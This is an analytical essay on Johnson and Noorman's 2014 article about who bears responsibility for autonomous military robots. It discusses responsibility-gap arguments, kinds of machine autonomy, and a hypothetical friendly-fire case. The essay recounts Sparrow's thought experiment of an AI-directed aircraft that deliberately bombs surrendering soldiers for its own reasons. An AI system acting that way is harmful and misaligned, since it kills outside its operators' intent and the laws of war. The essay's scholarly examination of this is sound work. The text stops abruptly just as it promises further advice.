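# Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman's "Responsibility Practices in Robotic Warfare"

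## The article and the problem it addresses

In May 2014 the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson and the technology scholar Merel Noorman published *Responsibility Practices in Robotic Warfare* in *Military Review* (volume 94, number 3, starting on page 12), the professional journal of the US Army. They argue that humans can remain responsible for what robots do even as the robots become more autonomous. They think responsibility is best understood as a set of practices that people build on the division of tasks among designers, commanders, operators and machines.

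Machine autonomy here means a machine's capacity to operate without moment-to-moment human direction. Johnson and Noorman find three separate meanings in this loose notion. The hard case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check* describes a case in which such a weapon attacks and the soldiers around it neither understand why nor had any chance to stop it, and asks whether no human would then be responsible. Philosophers call the alleged result a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

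### The authors and their readers

In 2014 Johnson was the Anne Shirley Carter Olsson Professor of Applied Ethics in the University of Virginia's engineering school, and Noorman was a postdoctoral fellow at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam. Johnson and Noorman (2014) list these posts in the winter issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, along with their funding from a National Science Foundation project called "Ethics for Developing Technologies: An Analysis of Artificial Agent Technology". The project uses "artificial agent" to mean a computational system that performs tasks on people's behalf with some independence from them, so the term covers search engines as well as drones.

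On January 24 and 25, 2013, the project held a workshop at the University of Virginia, where a small group of experts in robotics, computer science, philosophy, law and policy heard draft recommendations. Johnson and Noorman revised the draft and published it in the magazine as *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*. A shorter conference paper, *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), covers much the same material. They also wrote academic papers on military robots, including Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) and their joint paper *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014).

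Publishing in *Military Review* gave Johnson and Noorman a different readership. According to the journal's early 2013 *Organization Information*, its readers were mostly "senior company grade and field grade officers" (roughly, captains to colonels), along with high-ranking government civilians and researchers. Battalion-level officers wrote most of the contributions, and academics wrote some. The editors printed about 12,000 copies across editions in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and they aimed, among other things, to support the Army's training and the development of its doctrine. They called the journal refereed, but Tilburg University's record classes the article as a "Professional" publication. The officers who read the journal write orders and supervise the people who carry them out, so an argument that responsibility depends on how people divide up work concerns something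 they do every day.

Only four fragments of the article's text were available for this report, all from a library catalogue's summary. They are a remark that "at first glance" humans seem not to be responsible for autonomous robot behavior, the phrase "Autonomy as high-end automation", a sentence saying that the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory panel) called for changes to existing interfaces, and the thesis about practices and tasks. Anything fuller comes from Johnson and Noorman's academic papers and is attributed to those papers by name.

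The article came out during a public dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because of doubts about who would answer for the people they killed. The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons the same month. In 2013 nongovernmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to World Politics Review's *Crossing the Rubicon*, they modeled it on the efforts to ban land mines and cluster munitions. The same year Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, called for a moratorium. Some people who worried about the weapons did not want to stop them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed programming robots to obey the rules of engagement,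 and the computer scientist Thomas Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, thought that as robots learned more, people might come to blame the robots themselves. But most of the public argument was still about remotely piloted drones. Three months after Johnson and Noorman's article, Carafano (2014), in *Autonomous Military Technology*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, described the dispute over autonomous weapons as a storm still gathering behind the one over drones.

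### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. A soldier who presses the button that deploys a drone has this kind of responsibility. As the *Principles* paper describes the case, the soldier has directions about when to press it and when not to, and training and military culture reinforce them. Passing a task to someone else does not necessarily end the duty. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler 2026) opens with a remark to that effect from Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony on radiation safety.

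Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened. Someone who bears it is answerable for an outcome and open to blame or punishment. For example, a court-martial assigns this kind of responsibility when it convicts an officer for ordering a drone strike that broke the rules of engagement and killed a civilian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign such responsibility.

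Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it. A commander who must tell a board of inquiry why she approved a strike is accountable to the board, even if it decides she did nothing wrong.

A weapon might fail in such an unusual way that nobody deserves punishment for the deaths, but particular officers would still owe an explanation, and particular engineers would still have a duty to find the fault before anyone used the weapon again. A gap in blame therefore does not necessarily mean a gap in other kinds of responsibility. The original argument was mainly about blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later built on this point and distinguished several kinds of responsibility gap.

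### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named the gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with the ordinary practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, which depends on their having control over it. An operator who runs a machine as the manual describes knows what it will do and is responsible for the result. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator lacked that control and is not to blame. Matthias argued that neither manufacturer nor operator can, even in principle, predict the future behavior of machines that learn, so neither can bear moral responsibility or legal liability for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

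The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war and drew the conclusion that Matthias had set aside. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signaled their surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify the killing, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Whom should we try? His argument runs as follows:

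1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, civilian deaths above all.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot fairly bear that responsibility.
3. The officer who orders its use cannot fairly bear it.
4. The machine cannot bear it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow first defends the just-war premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for the decision means we "treat our enemy like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. That entitlement is closer to accountability than to blame, though he does not separate the two. He also makes the practical argument that if investigators cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, prosecution becomes pointless,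 with disastrous effects on how armies fight. Sparrow accepts that nobody may be to blame in some cases, such as accidents, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. He suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because no one takes responsibility for the decision about whom they kill.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, provided that they were not negligent. First, they may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. Second, and more important to Sparrow, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. This holds more as the system becomes more autonomous, and at some point blaming the programmers would be like blaming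 parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, and Sparrow notes that armed forces prefer this answer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, it may be similar enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. This concession is substantial because Matthias's argument rests on unpredictability. Sparrow therefore needs a stronger claim, and argues that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so its orders influence what it does but do not determine it. Punishing the officer for that choice would mean punishing someone for a decision they did not control. Sparrow does not say at what level of autonomy this begins, and he admits that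 the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. According to Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people can take seriously. A victim's family would not be satisfied to learn that the robot's gears were grinding for lack of oil. A machine that could suffer in the required way would be a moral person. Its death in battle should trouble us as much as a human soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place. Sparrow compares machines that fall between ordinary weapons and moral persons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot be held responsible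 for what they do.

Sparrow does not argue separately that his list of candidates for responsibility is complete, and critics have tried to add to it. Champagne and Tonkens agree with him that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict, but they propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, with no other causal link to the robots' actions. Sparrow questioned whether it would be fair to hold the commander responsible, and the same question applies to the person who signs, though consent may partly answer it.

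The more obvious solution is to require a human to approve each attack. Sparrow grants that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it would last. Combat is getting faster than human decision-making, enemies can jam the radio link between weapon and operator, and once one state fields weapons that need no approval, others have a strong incentive to follow. Even with human approval, it can be unclear how far the human is responsible. For example, a fighter pilot may make the final decision but rely on a computer that mistakes a friend for a foe.

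Sparrow directs the argument of *Killer Robots* at weapons more capable than the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he regards as comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. He argues that an army using the more capable weapons would do an injustice either to the dead, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame for something beyond his or her control.

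Johnson and Noorman accept much of this. In the *Recommendations* they grant that humans will not be able to directly control or fully predict how some artificial agents behave in specific circumstances. Like Sparrow, they refuse to shift responsibility onto the machines, and they do not need to dispute his view of what a just war requires. They reject the premise that nobody can fairly hold humans responsible for the behavior of a machine that they neither directly control nor fully predict. Matthias uses this premise to argue from unpredictable machines to a responsibility gap, and Sparrow, in his stronger version of the argument, uses it to excuse the programmer and the commander.

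## What "autonomous" means for a military robot

How much control and foresight people give up when they field a robot depends on the kind of autonomy it has. Johnson and Noorman distinguish three conceptions (p. 14): autonomy as high-end automation, autonomy as something other than automation, and collaborative autonomy. In a popular essay in *Reason*, "Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check," Johnson matched each conception with a Pentagon document from between 2009 and 2012, so the department had used the word in three ways within about three years.

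### Three conceptions

As an illustration, take an unarmed surveillance aircraft that has to photograph a bridge and return.

High-end automation is the far end of a scale on which machines take over more and more steps of a task. People specify the steps in advance, and the machine makes only small adjustments within them, such as correcting for a crosswind. Johnson's example is a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which autonomy makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing.'" For instance, an officer enters a list of waypoints and the aircraft flies from one to the next, so anyone with the list knows where the aircraft should be. If it strays over a border, investigators can check the list, the person who entered it, the software and the maintenance records. Thermostats and traffic lights also run unattended, as Johnson points out in Reason, and they raise no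 great puzzle about responsibility.

The second conception distinguishes autonomy from automation. People specify a goal and some limits in advance, such as rules or norms, but leave the steps open. The article describes autonomous robots as more flexible and less predictable than automated ones in deciding how to operate. Johnson and Noorman find this usage in the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems. Roboticists often draw a similar line. Goodrich and colleagues describe a common contrast in which automation means, roughly, a machine carrying out fixed patterns of action whether or not they achieve the desired effect.

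Here the officer enters the bridge's coordinates, a deadline and some areas to avoid, and the software computes a route from the wind and terrain, so two flights to the same bridge may take different routes. The officer can still predict that the aircraft will reach the bridge and stay out of the forbidden areas if the software works. She is responsible for the goal and the limits she set rather than for each turn. If the aircraft passes low over a village and causes a panic, she may have to explain why she did not mark the village as an area to avoid, and the designers may have to explain why their software allowed low flight over houses.

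Collaborative autonomy belongs to a team in which machines respond to people and people keep the key decisions. Johnson draws on a 2009 Pentagon roadmap in which people and machines exchange information. In its illustration, an aircraft meets a storm and sends its operator a request to divert east. People specify the goal and which decisions must be referred to them, and the software determines the rest, including whether a situation calls for a request. The operator can count on the aircraft not to make a major change of course without approval, provided the software recognizes that approval is needed. The route also depends on her answers. In principle, this makes responsibility easy to assign, because a particular person approved the change.

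The approval may not mean much, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the US cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis defensive system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because their captains thought Aegis gave its crew information that they lacked. An operator who sees the storm only through the aircraft's own sensors, and has ten seconds to answer, is in a similar position. A policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), describes agency in such teams as a spectrum, with more for the human at one end and more for the machine at the other. So calling a system "collaborative" does not show how much the human decides.

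A single flight could also involve all three kinds of autonomy. The aircraft might follow waypoints to the border, compute its own route from there, and request permission before descending. The three conceptions are therefore more useful for classifying a machine's functions than whole machines.

### The Defense Science Board's report

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had reached a similar view for engineering reasons. The Board's task force had instructions to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively. It reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", which try to rank systems by how much they do without people. It concluded that the levels did not particularly help designers and were even counterproductive, because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also wrongly imply that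 machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a vehicle to work at one level for an entire mission. The task force's briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), recommend abandoning efforts to define levels.

In their place the task force proposed a framework for design decisions. For each cognitive function, such as planning the mission or detecting a fault, designers decide explicitly whether a person, a computer or both will perform it. This division of work may change between phases of a mission, and between the commander, the section leader and the pilot. The framework is also meant to expose trade-offs. For example, tuning a system for situations its designers understand well makes its results more precise there but the system more brittle elsewhere.

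The slides list "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. The phrase presumably refers to people who have a duty without the power to carry it out, such as an operator who must answer for an aircraft whose route she cannot change. This differs from the philosophers' responsibility gap because people create it when they divide the work and can fix it by dividing the work differently, which fits Johnson and Noorman's argument well.

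"Responsibility Practices in Robotic Warfare" cites the Board's call to change interfaces. The call matters here because an interface determines what an operator can see and when she can step in, and therefore what she can reasonably answer for. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), which appeared online the same month, relies more on the Board's report. Johnson takes the report to suggest that military development will focus less on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. She treats this as evidence that technology does not develop along a single path toward machines that nobody understands.

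The task force wanted both more autonomy and better collaboration. It put collaboration at the center, and it thought the value of unmanned systems lay in extending what people can do rather than replacing them. It also concluded that the Pentagon was underusing autonomy, and it wanted training that would build operators' trust in autonomous systems.

The report is also hard to place among the three conceptions. Johnson quotes its definition of autonomy as an example of high-end automation, yet its framework fits collaborative autonomy much better. The Defense Science Board also lists both waypoint navigation and path planning as proven autonomous capabilities. Waypoint navigation belongs to high-end automation, but path planning, at least in the illustration above, belongs to the conception that leaves the steps open. Since one document can mix the three conceptions, they look more like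 ways of talking than rival schools.

Johnson approaches autonomy in a similar way to the Board. In Reason she breaks an armed drone's mission into tasks and asks who does each. In one arrangement, people decide to send the drone, judge whether there are appropriate targets and whether the evidence rules out noncombatants nearby, and decide to attack. The drone navigates, sends back images and carries out the attack. A fully autonomous drone would do all of this. Johnson replies that people would still have decided to delegate the tasks, set the parameters for the machine's decisions, and judged it reliable enough to use. This is true, but Sparrow's argument is about the decision to kill the particular individuals who died, and none of those people made that decision.

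### Autonomy as a metaphor

Noorman and Johnson had already written about this subject in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, published in the March 2014 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. They argue that "autonomy" is a metaphor when applied to robots, and that because of it, people in debates often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box whose inner workings nobody examines. They think the questions about responsibility change significantly once we look at how designers understand autonomy and "make" it.

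The metaphor matters because the human and technical meanings differ so much. In moral philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control what she does. Computer scientists tend to call a system autonomous if it can perform complex tasks in unpredictable environments for long periods without a human in the loop. Only the first meaning is directly connected with blame. In the *Principles* paper, Johnson and Noorman warn that people who confuse the two meanings may wrongly infer that machines can be responsible for what they do, or that humans are less responsible for it.

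This weakens Sparrow's case for excusing the officer, which depends on the weapon *choosing* its targets. If "choosing" is a metaphor, the weapon is only running a program whose output nobody fully predicted, and his concession about artillery applies. Sparrow could answer that he means future machines that would literally choose. The argument about metaphor does not show that such machines are impossible, so it supports holding humans responsible only when a machine's "choices" are nothing like ours.

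This criticism applies less to Matthias, who had already examined how the systems work. As Johnson notes, he described four types of learning system and showed how the designer loses control in each. Noorman and Johnson acknowledge him as an exception.

Like the academic paper, the *Military Review* article sorts out what "autonomy" means before asking who is responsible. Its thesis is simpler. It concerns practices and the division of tasks, and does not depend on metaphors or black boxes. This suits readers who cannot redesign a robot but can decide who watches it. However, the article gives less prominence to designers than the academic paper does, although they fix much of what an operator can see and do long before an officer assigns anyone a task. The article's three labels might also suggest to an officer that a robot simply comes with one kind of autonomy, whereas the word "negotiating"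 in the academic paper's title implies that people work out what its autonomy will be.

### Systems that learn

The three conceptions differ in what people specify: the steps, the goal and its limits, or the decisions that must come back to a person. Software that learns from data is harder to place among them. Its designers supply examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the software until it scores well. The research organization CNA (2017) observed that AI developers had become closer to "data collectors" and "trainers" than to traditional programmers, and called AI fundamentally unpredictable.

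Suppose the surveillance aircraft carries a trained image recognizer that picks out military vehicles to photograph. The aircraft may follow its waypoints perfectly and so look like high-end automation, but nobody wrote the steps by which it recognizes a vehicle, and nobody can list the mistakes it will make. If it also plans its own route, it may not pursue the officer's goal of finding military vehicles. If most of the vehicles in the training photographs were parked on sand, the software may steer toward sand. Adding a human does not necessarily help. The aircraft might send a request to a person whenever the recognizer is unsure, but the estimate of uncertainty also comes from training, so the recognizer can be wrong even when it reports high confidence.

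This is a serious objection to the classification, which sorts machines by how much people leave them to decide during a mission and assumes that their predictability follows from this. A learning system can have very little discretion and still behave in ways no one predicted. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) instead distinguish semi-autonomous robots from learning autonomous ones, though they hold that commanders typically remain responsible for both.

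It also matters when the learning happens. Matthias had in mind machines that change their own rules while they operate. Testers who examine such a machine in March may learn little about how it will behave in June. Designers can instead stop the learning before deployment, so that soldiers use the same software the testers examined. Even fixed software is difficult to test. The Defense Science Board slides call for new methods because testers struggle to list all the conditions a system might meet and users often cannot see the basis for its decisions.

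Johnson and Noorman can reply that they never promised to predict what a machine will learn. In the *Principles* paper they expect people to understand in general how learning agents work and to set the conditions under which the agents may operate. Johnson adds that deciding to put an incomprehensible and uncontrollable machine into operation does not commit people to accepting that nobody is responsible for it. She cites Santoro and colleagues, who deny that it is always unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and gives the example of strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. On this view, the classification only has to help us find the people who made decisions about the machine. Learning adds to their number, because people also chose the examples, decided when to stop the training, and approved the system for use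 in a particular place.

The reply works well for accountability and for duties to prevent harm, but less well for blame. Strict liability determines who pays, but not whether anyone deserves punishment. An officer who deploys the recognizer over snow, knowing that nobody has tested it there, takes a reckless risk and can be blamed for it. If she deploys it after thorough tests and it makes an error that the tests gave no sign of, she is more like Matthias's operator whose brakes fail without warning.

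Sparrow's comparison with artillery helps only up to a point, because gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, but somebody has to measure how often a learning system goes wrong in conditions like those where soldiers will use it. An officer who understands in general how training works still won't know which vehicles the recognizer confuses. Johnson and Noorman expect reliability and safety to be the big issues for such agents. If they are right, the officer's share of the blame depends largely on who was responsible for testing the system and what they told her about the results.

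## Responsibility as a set of practices

Johnson and Noorman base their account of responsibility on how people divide work and on responsibility practices, the shared ways in which people assign duties, expect explanations and give blame or credit. The division of work determines who tests a weapon and who must give the results to the officer.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* gives the example of a newly hired engineer. She learns what the job involves from managers and colleagues, from manuals and codes of ethics, and from the habits of the office. By taking the job, she accepts its duties. If she neglects them, a colleague may speak to her about it, or her annual evaluation may suffer. After a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. In Reason, Johnson adds practices that cover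 a whole system of people and machines rather than one person's job, such as legal liability, insurance and criticism in the media.

With these two pieces filling in the steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To field a robot, people divide a job among themselves and machines. Even if the robot performs every step of a mission, people delegated those steps, set its limits and judged it reliable enough.
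2. Practices built on that division settle what each person must do, who must explain a failure and who may get the blame.
3. People make both the division and the practices, and they can change them.
4. The same robot can therefore operate under practices that make someone answerable for its behavior or under practices that make nobody answerable.
5. So whether anyone is responsible for what a robot does depends on human decisions and does not follow from the technology.

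The conclusion leaves room for a responsibility gap. Johnson and Noorman reject only Matthias's view that complex technology makes one inevitable. According to *Recommendations*, if a gap opens, it will be because people chose to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility to human decision makers. Johnson grants in *Reason* that future generations might make that choice because they find the benefits worth the risks.

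### A friendly-fire case

Suppose a commander sends an unmanned aircraft to patrol a stretch of sky and clears it to fire on hostile aircraft without asking anyone. It sends a radio query to every aircraft it meets, and friendly ones should answer with a code. It meets a friendly transport whose transponder has failed, and gets no answer. The recognition software uses the transport's radar image and heading to classify it as hostile, and the unmanned aircraft fires, killing five people.

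Suppose first that the people involved had divided the work well. The designer had to decide how the software treats silence and tell the military her decision. The tester had to try the software on friendly aircraft, including some with dead transponders, and report how often it would have fired. He found one wrongful shot in every 2,000 encounters. The commander had to choose where and when the aircraft could fire, and she expected about 400 encounters with friendly aircraft during the campaign. If each encounter carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 18 percent. She could have closed the sector to friendly traffic or required approval for each shot. The operator had to compare every target with the flight schedule and had 20 seconds to cancel.

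A board of inquiry can now ask why the designer let silence count against an aircraft and what the operator did with his 20 seconds. It can also ask whether the tester's figure reached the commander and, if so, why she accepted a risk of 18 percent. All four owe an answer, though perhaps only one, or none, deserves blame. If the transport was on the schedule and the operator never looked, much of the blame is his. If someone had left it off, the board has to question whoever keeps the schedule.

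In another case, the aircraft, software and dead transponder are the same, but the contract called only for tests with working transponders. The tester ran those, and the software passed. The designer assumed that an operator would catch anything unusual. The commander relied on the certificate that the aircraft was fit for service. Under the manual, the operator was the "supervisor" of six aircraft at once and had three seconds to cancel a shot. Everyone did what the rules required, and each can truthfully tell the board that silent transponders were somebody else's job. A flight recorder would show which program fired and when, but not whose duty it was to consider silent transponders.

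The fourth step of the argument is that the difference in who must answer comes entirely from how people arranged the work, since the machine is identical in both versions. I see no good way for someone who thinks the gap is inevitable to resist this step for accountability. The third step is less secure. One office wrote the contract and another wrote the manual, perhaps years apart, and nobody may ever have decided that no one would answer for a silent transponder. *Recommendations* describes technologies and the practices around them as the accumulated result of many people's decisions. People could have prevented the gap in this case, but that is a weaker claim than saying they chose it.

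### Drones and the US armed forces

In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, published online in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in October 2013, Noorman had already applied the idea to the arrival of drones, mainly in the US armed forces. She argues that whether people are responsible for robotic systems, and how far, is the outcome of continuing negotiations among the people involved. They negotiate over what the technology should do and mean, how to interpret responsibility, and whom to assign it to.

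*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* draws its drone examples from this paper. To use drones, the armed forces had to write new procedures, retrain pilots and rethink their strategies, and the way they made decisions changed. People then had to work out new practices for assigning responsibility, both inside and outside the military. Johnson and Noorman take the growing press debate over drone warfare as a sign that the United States was still developing its norms, policies and laws.

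The drone case supports the claim that responsibility practices change when the work changes, but it gives less reason to expect them to change soon enough. According to Johnson and Noorman, engineers had been developing drones for more than fifty years before discussion of responsibility for them gained momentum. Most of these drones also had a human pilot on the ground who fired the weapon, so the military had to rethink the pilot's duties but did not have to assign responsibility for a decision that no person had made.

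The *Military Review* article and Noorman's paper both use the concept of responsibility practices, but the article bases these practices on the distribution of tasks, while her paper bases them on negotiation. A distribution of tasks sounds like something a staff officer can draw up on a chart. In a negotiation, some parties have more power than others. A manufacturer with good lawyers may end up with fewer duties than a drone crew, so a well-established practice can still be unfair.

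### Assigned blame and deserved blame

This is a problem for the second step of the argument. According to *Recommendations*, the practices in force in a given setting determine who is responsible there. Taken literally, this means an army could make operators responsible by always punishing them. Such a practice is plausible, since *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens 2013) states that the US military certifies all equipment in the field as fit for service, so that sole responsibility rests with the operator and not the manufacturer. In the badly arranged version of the friendly-fire case, that rule would let the board punish an operator who had three seconds to stop a shot while watching five other aircraft, which Sparrow would rightly call unjust.

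Johnson writes in Reason that if someone deploys a learning system that turns out to be dangerous and incomprehensible, we "would (or should)" hold the designer or user responsible. This wording blurs the difference between predicting how people will assign responsibility and judging how they should. The judgment needs a standard that does not come from the practice itself, and the usual one is that people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee.

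Johnson and Noorman can accept that standard, because practices distribute control and knowledge as well as blame. In the well-arranged version, people had divided the work so that the commander knew the error rate and could close the sector. If accepting the risk was reckless, she deserves blame by the ordinary standard.

Practices can also produce ignorance. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that describing accidental killings of civilians in US drone campaigns as "honest errors" wrongly excuses those involved, and they point to practices within the military that distort what its members know. If they are right, "I didn't know" is a weaker excuse than it seems. But they also describe an institution whose practices protect its own members from blame, which is a reason for caution among Johnson and Noorman's more hopeful readers.

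In some cases, nobody will deserve blame for a harm, because everyone worked carefully and the risk was reasonable. Johnson and Noorman can accept this, since the commander would still owe an explanation. Sparrow objects only to weapons for which this lack of blame is the typical result. How typical it would be depends on how often armies test and restrict their weapons as in the first version of the case, and neither side offers evidence about that.

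### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens try to make the blame fair through consent. A president or top general, for example, would have to sign their "blank check" as a condition of holding office, and would also get the credit when the robots do well. If the risk makes her uncomfortable, she should not deploy the robots, and if nobody will sign, nobody should deploy them. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when she did not clearly cause it. They admit that this works like scapegoating, but think consent removes the arbitrariness.

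Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think that enough refusals might halt development. They also consider a cynic who expects a new volunteer to replace each signatory who goes to prison. They reply that people learn from debacles, so volunteers should become rarer.

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) rejects the proposal because he thinks blame requires fault. Suppose the commander in the friendly-fire case had signed such a check. If she was reckless about the 18 percent, she deserves blame whether or not she signed, and if she was not at fault, signing beforehand cannot put her at fault. Kiener thinks people can instead make themselves *answerable* for harm, even after it has happened. A commander whom the board has cleared could still commit to explaining the deaths to the families.

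I think Kiener is right about blame, and his alternative suits an account built on practices better than the blank check does. But Johnson and Noorman come close to the blank check themselves. In *Recommendations* they quote with approval two computer scientists, Mamdani and Pitt, who want an artificial agent's owner to assume responsibility for "all possible behavior" while it acts on its own. Unlike the blank check, Johnson and Noorman's account also gives designers, testers and buyers duties of their own, which everyone might be tempted to forget if one person at the top signs for everything. The blank check may also be impractical. *A Moral Bind?* questions whether a related proposal, by Taddeo and Blanchard, is feasible given the incentives likely to exist within militaries. For instance, an officer who needs a successful deployment for her next promotion may sign too easily.

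### Victims outside the practice

In *Reason*, Johnson expects existing legal liability, insurance and public criticism to keep people answerable for the robots they create, which is a more confident claim than the thesis requires. It is plausible for cars. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, notes that companies such as Volvo intend to accept strict liability for their self-driving cars, and that the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to make them safe. But the same article quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro as saying, "You don't really have liability in war." The US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, Asaro says, but someone wrongly targeted by the weapon has "no real legal recourse."

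A defender of Johnson can fairly point out that the relatives of someone killed by an ordinary bomb have much the same trouble, so autonomy did not create it. Armies also have courts-martial and boards of inquiry, which do not depend on a victim's lawsuit. These points support the thesis that people decide who answers for a robot, but they do not support the prediction. Of the three systems Johnson names, liability and insurance do little for the victims of war, and the third, public criticism, requires that the public hear about a strike.

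The friendly-fire case makes the argument look better than it should on this point. The dead crew belonged to the same forces as the people who sent the unmanned aircraft, and their comrades would press for an inquiry. If the transport had carried foreign civilians, their relatives would have been outside the community whose practices determine who owes an explanation to whom. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to that explanation. An army could provide one, for example by requiring investigators to report to the families, but the thesis does not make this likely.

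Asaro also claims that commanders feel less responsible as their systems become less predictable. A related effect has some experimental support. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants faced morally challenging situations with help from either an aggressive or a conservative AI system. The system's input influenced their decisions, and their explicit sense of responsibility fell with both versions. But an implicit measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, rose in the morally challenging situations. Such an experiment cannot show how a commander feels in war.

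Still, the finding matters more for Johnson and Noorman than for philosophers who think responsibility does not depend on anyone's attitudes. *Recommendations* counts guilt, shame and regret as part of a responsibility practice, so the practice is weaker if people stop feeling responsible. To remedy this, Asaro would require commanders to demonstrate full control of a system before using it in war, and he would start by prohibiting the automation of decisions to use lethal force. Johnson and Noorman cannot ask for that much in every case, given what they concede about control.

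### Many hands

Spreading tasks widely can also leave each person with so small a part that nobody feels obliged to answer for the result. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands in complex organizations. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) makes a similar point about war, where many people, decisions and technologies lead up to a use of force, and at each point others can hold those involved accountable or fail to.

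Responsibility need not shrink as more people share it. If the tester hid the error rate and the operator ignored the schedule, each neglected a duty that could have prevented the shot, and neither can use the other's negligence as an excuse. Kiener went further in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), arguing that the real difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

People do not always judge this way. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agent was a human or a machine. Across their three studies, blame depended on whether an agent had broken norms rather than on what kind of agent it was. These findings don't show who deserves blame, but members of a board of inquiry may judge the same way. If they come to see the aircraft as a culprit, they may go easier on the commander.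 This gives Johnson and Noorman a practical reason, in addition to their philosophical ones, for refusing to call machines responsible.

Their own examples do not fully solve the problem of many hands. For a hospital robot, *Recommendations* makes engineers responsible for adequate testing, the hospital for training the staff, and its purchasing representatives for checking that the robot fits the hospital's procedures. Nobody on the list has to check that these duties fit together. Nobody had that job in the second version of the friendly-fire case either. An army could assign it by requiring one named officer to find out, before the first flight, which conditions nobody had tested.

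## What the article asks of the military

Appointing such an officer requires authority over both testers and operators, and *Military Review* is written for people with that kind of authority. But the library summary of Johnson and Noorman's article lists no recommendations for them. It gives the thesis that people build responsibility practices on a distribution of tasks, and it mentions the Defense Science Board's call for changes to existing interfaces. The advice in the next paragraph is an inference from those two points.

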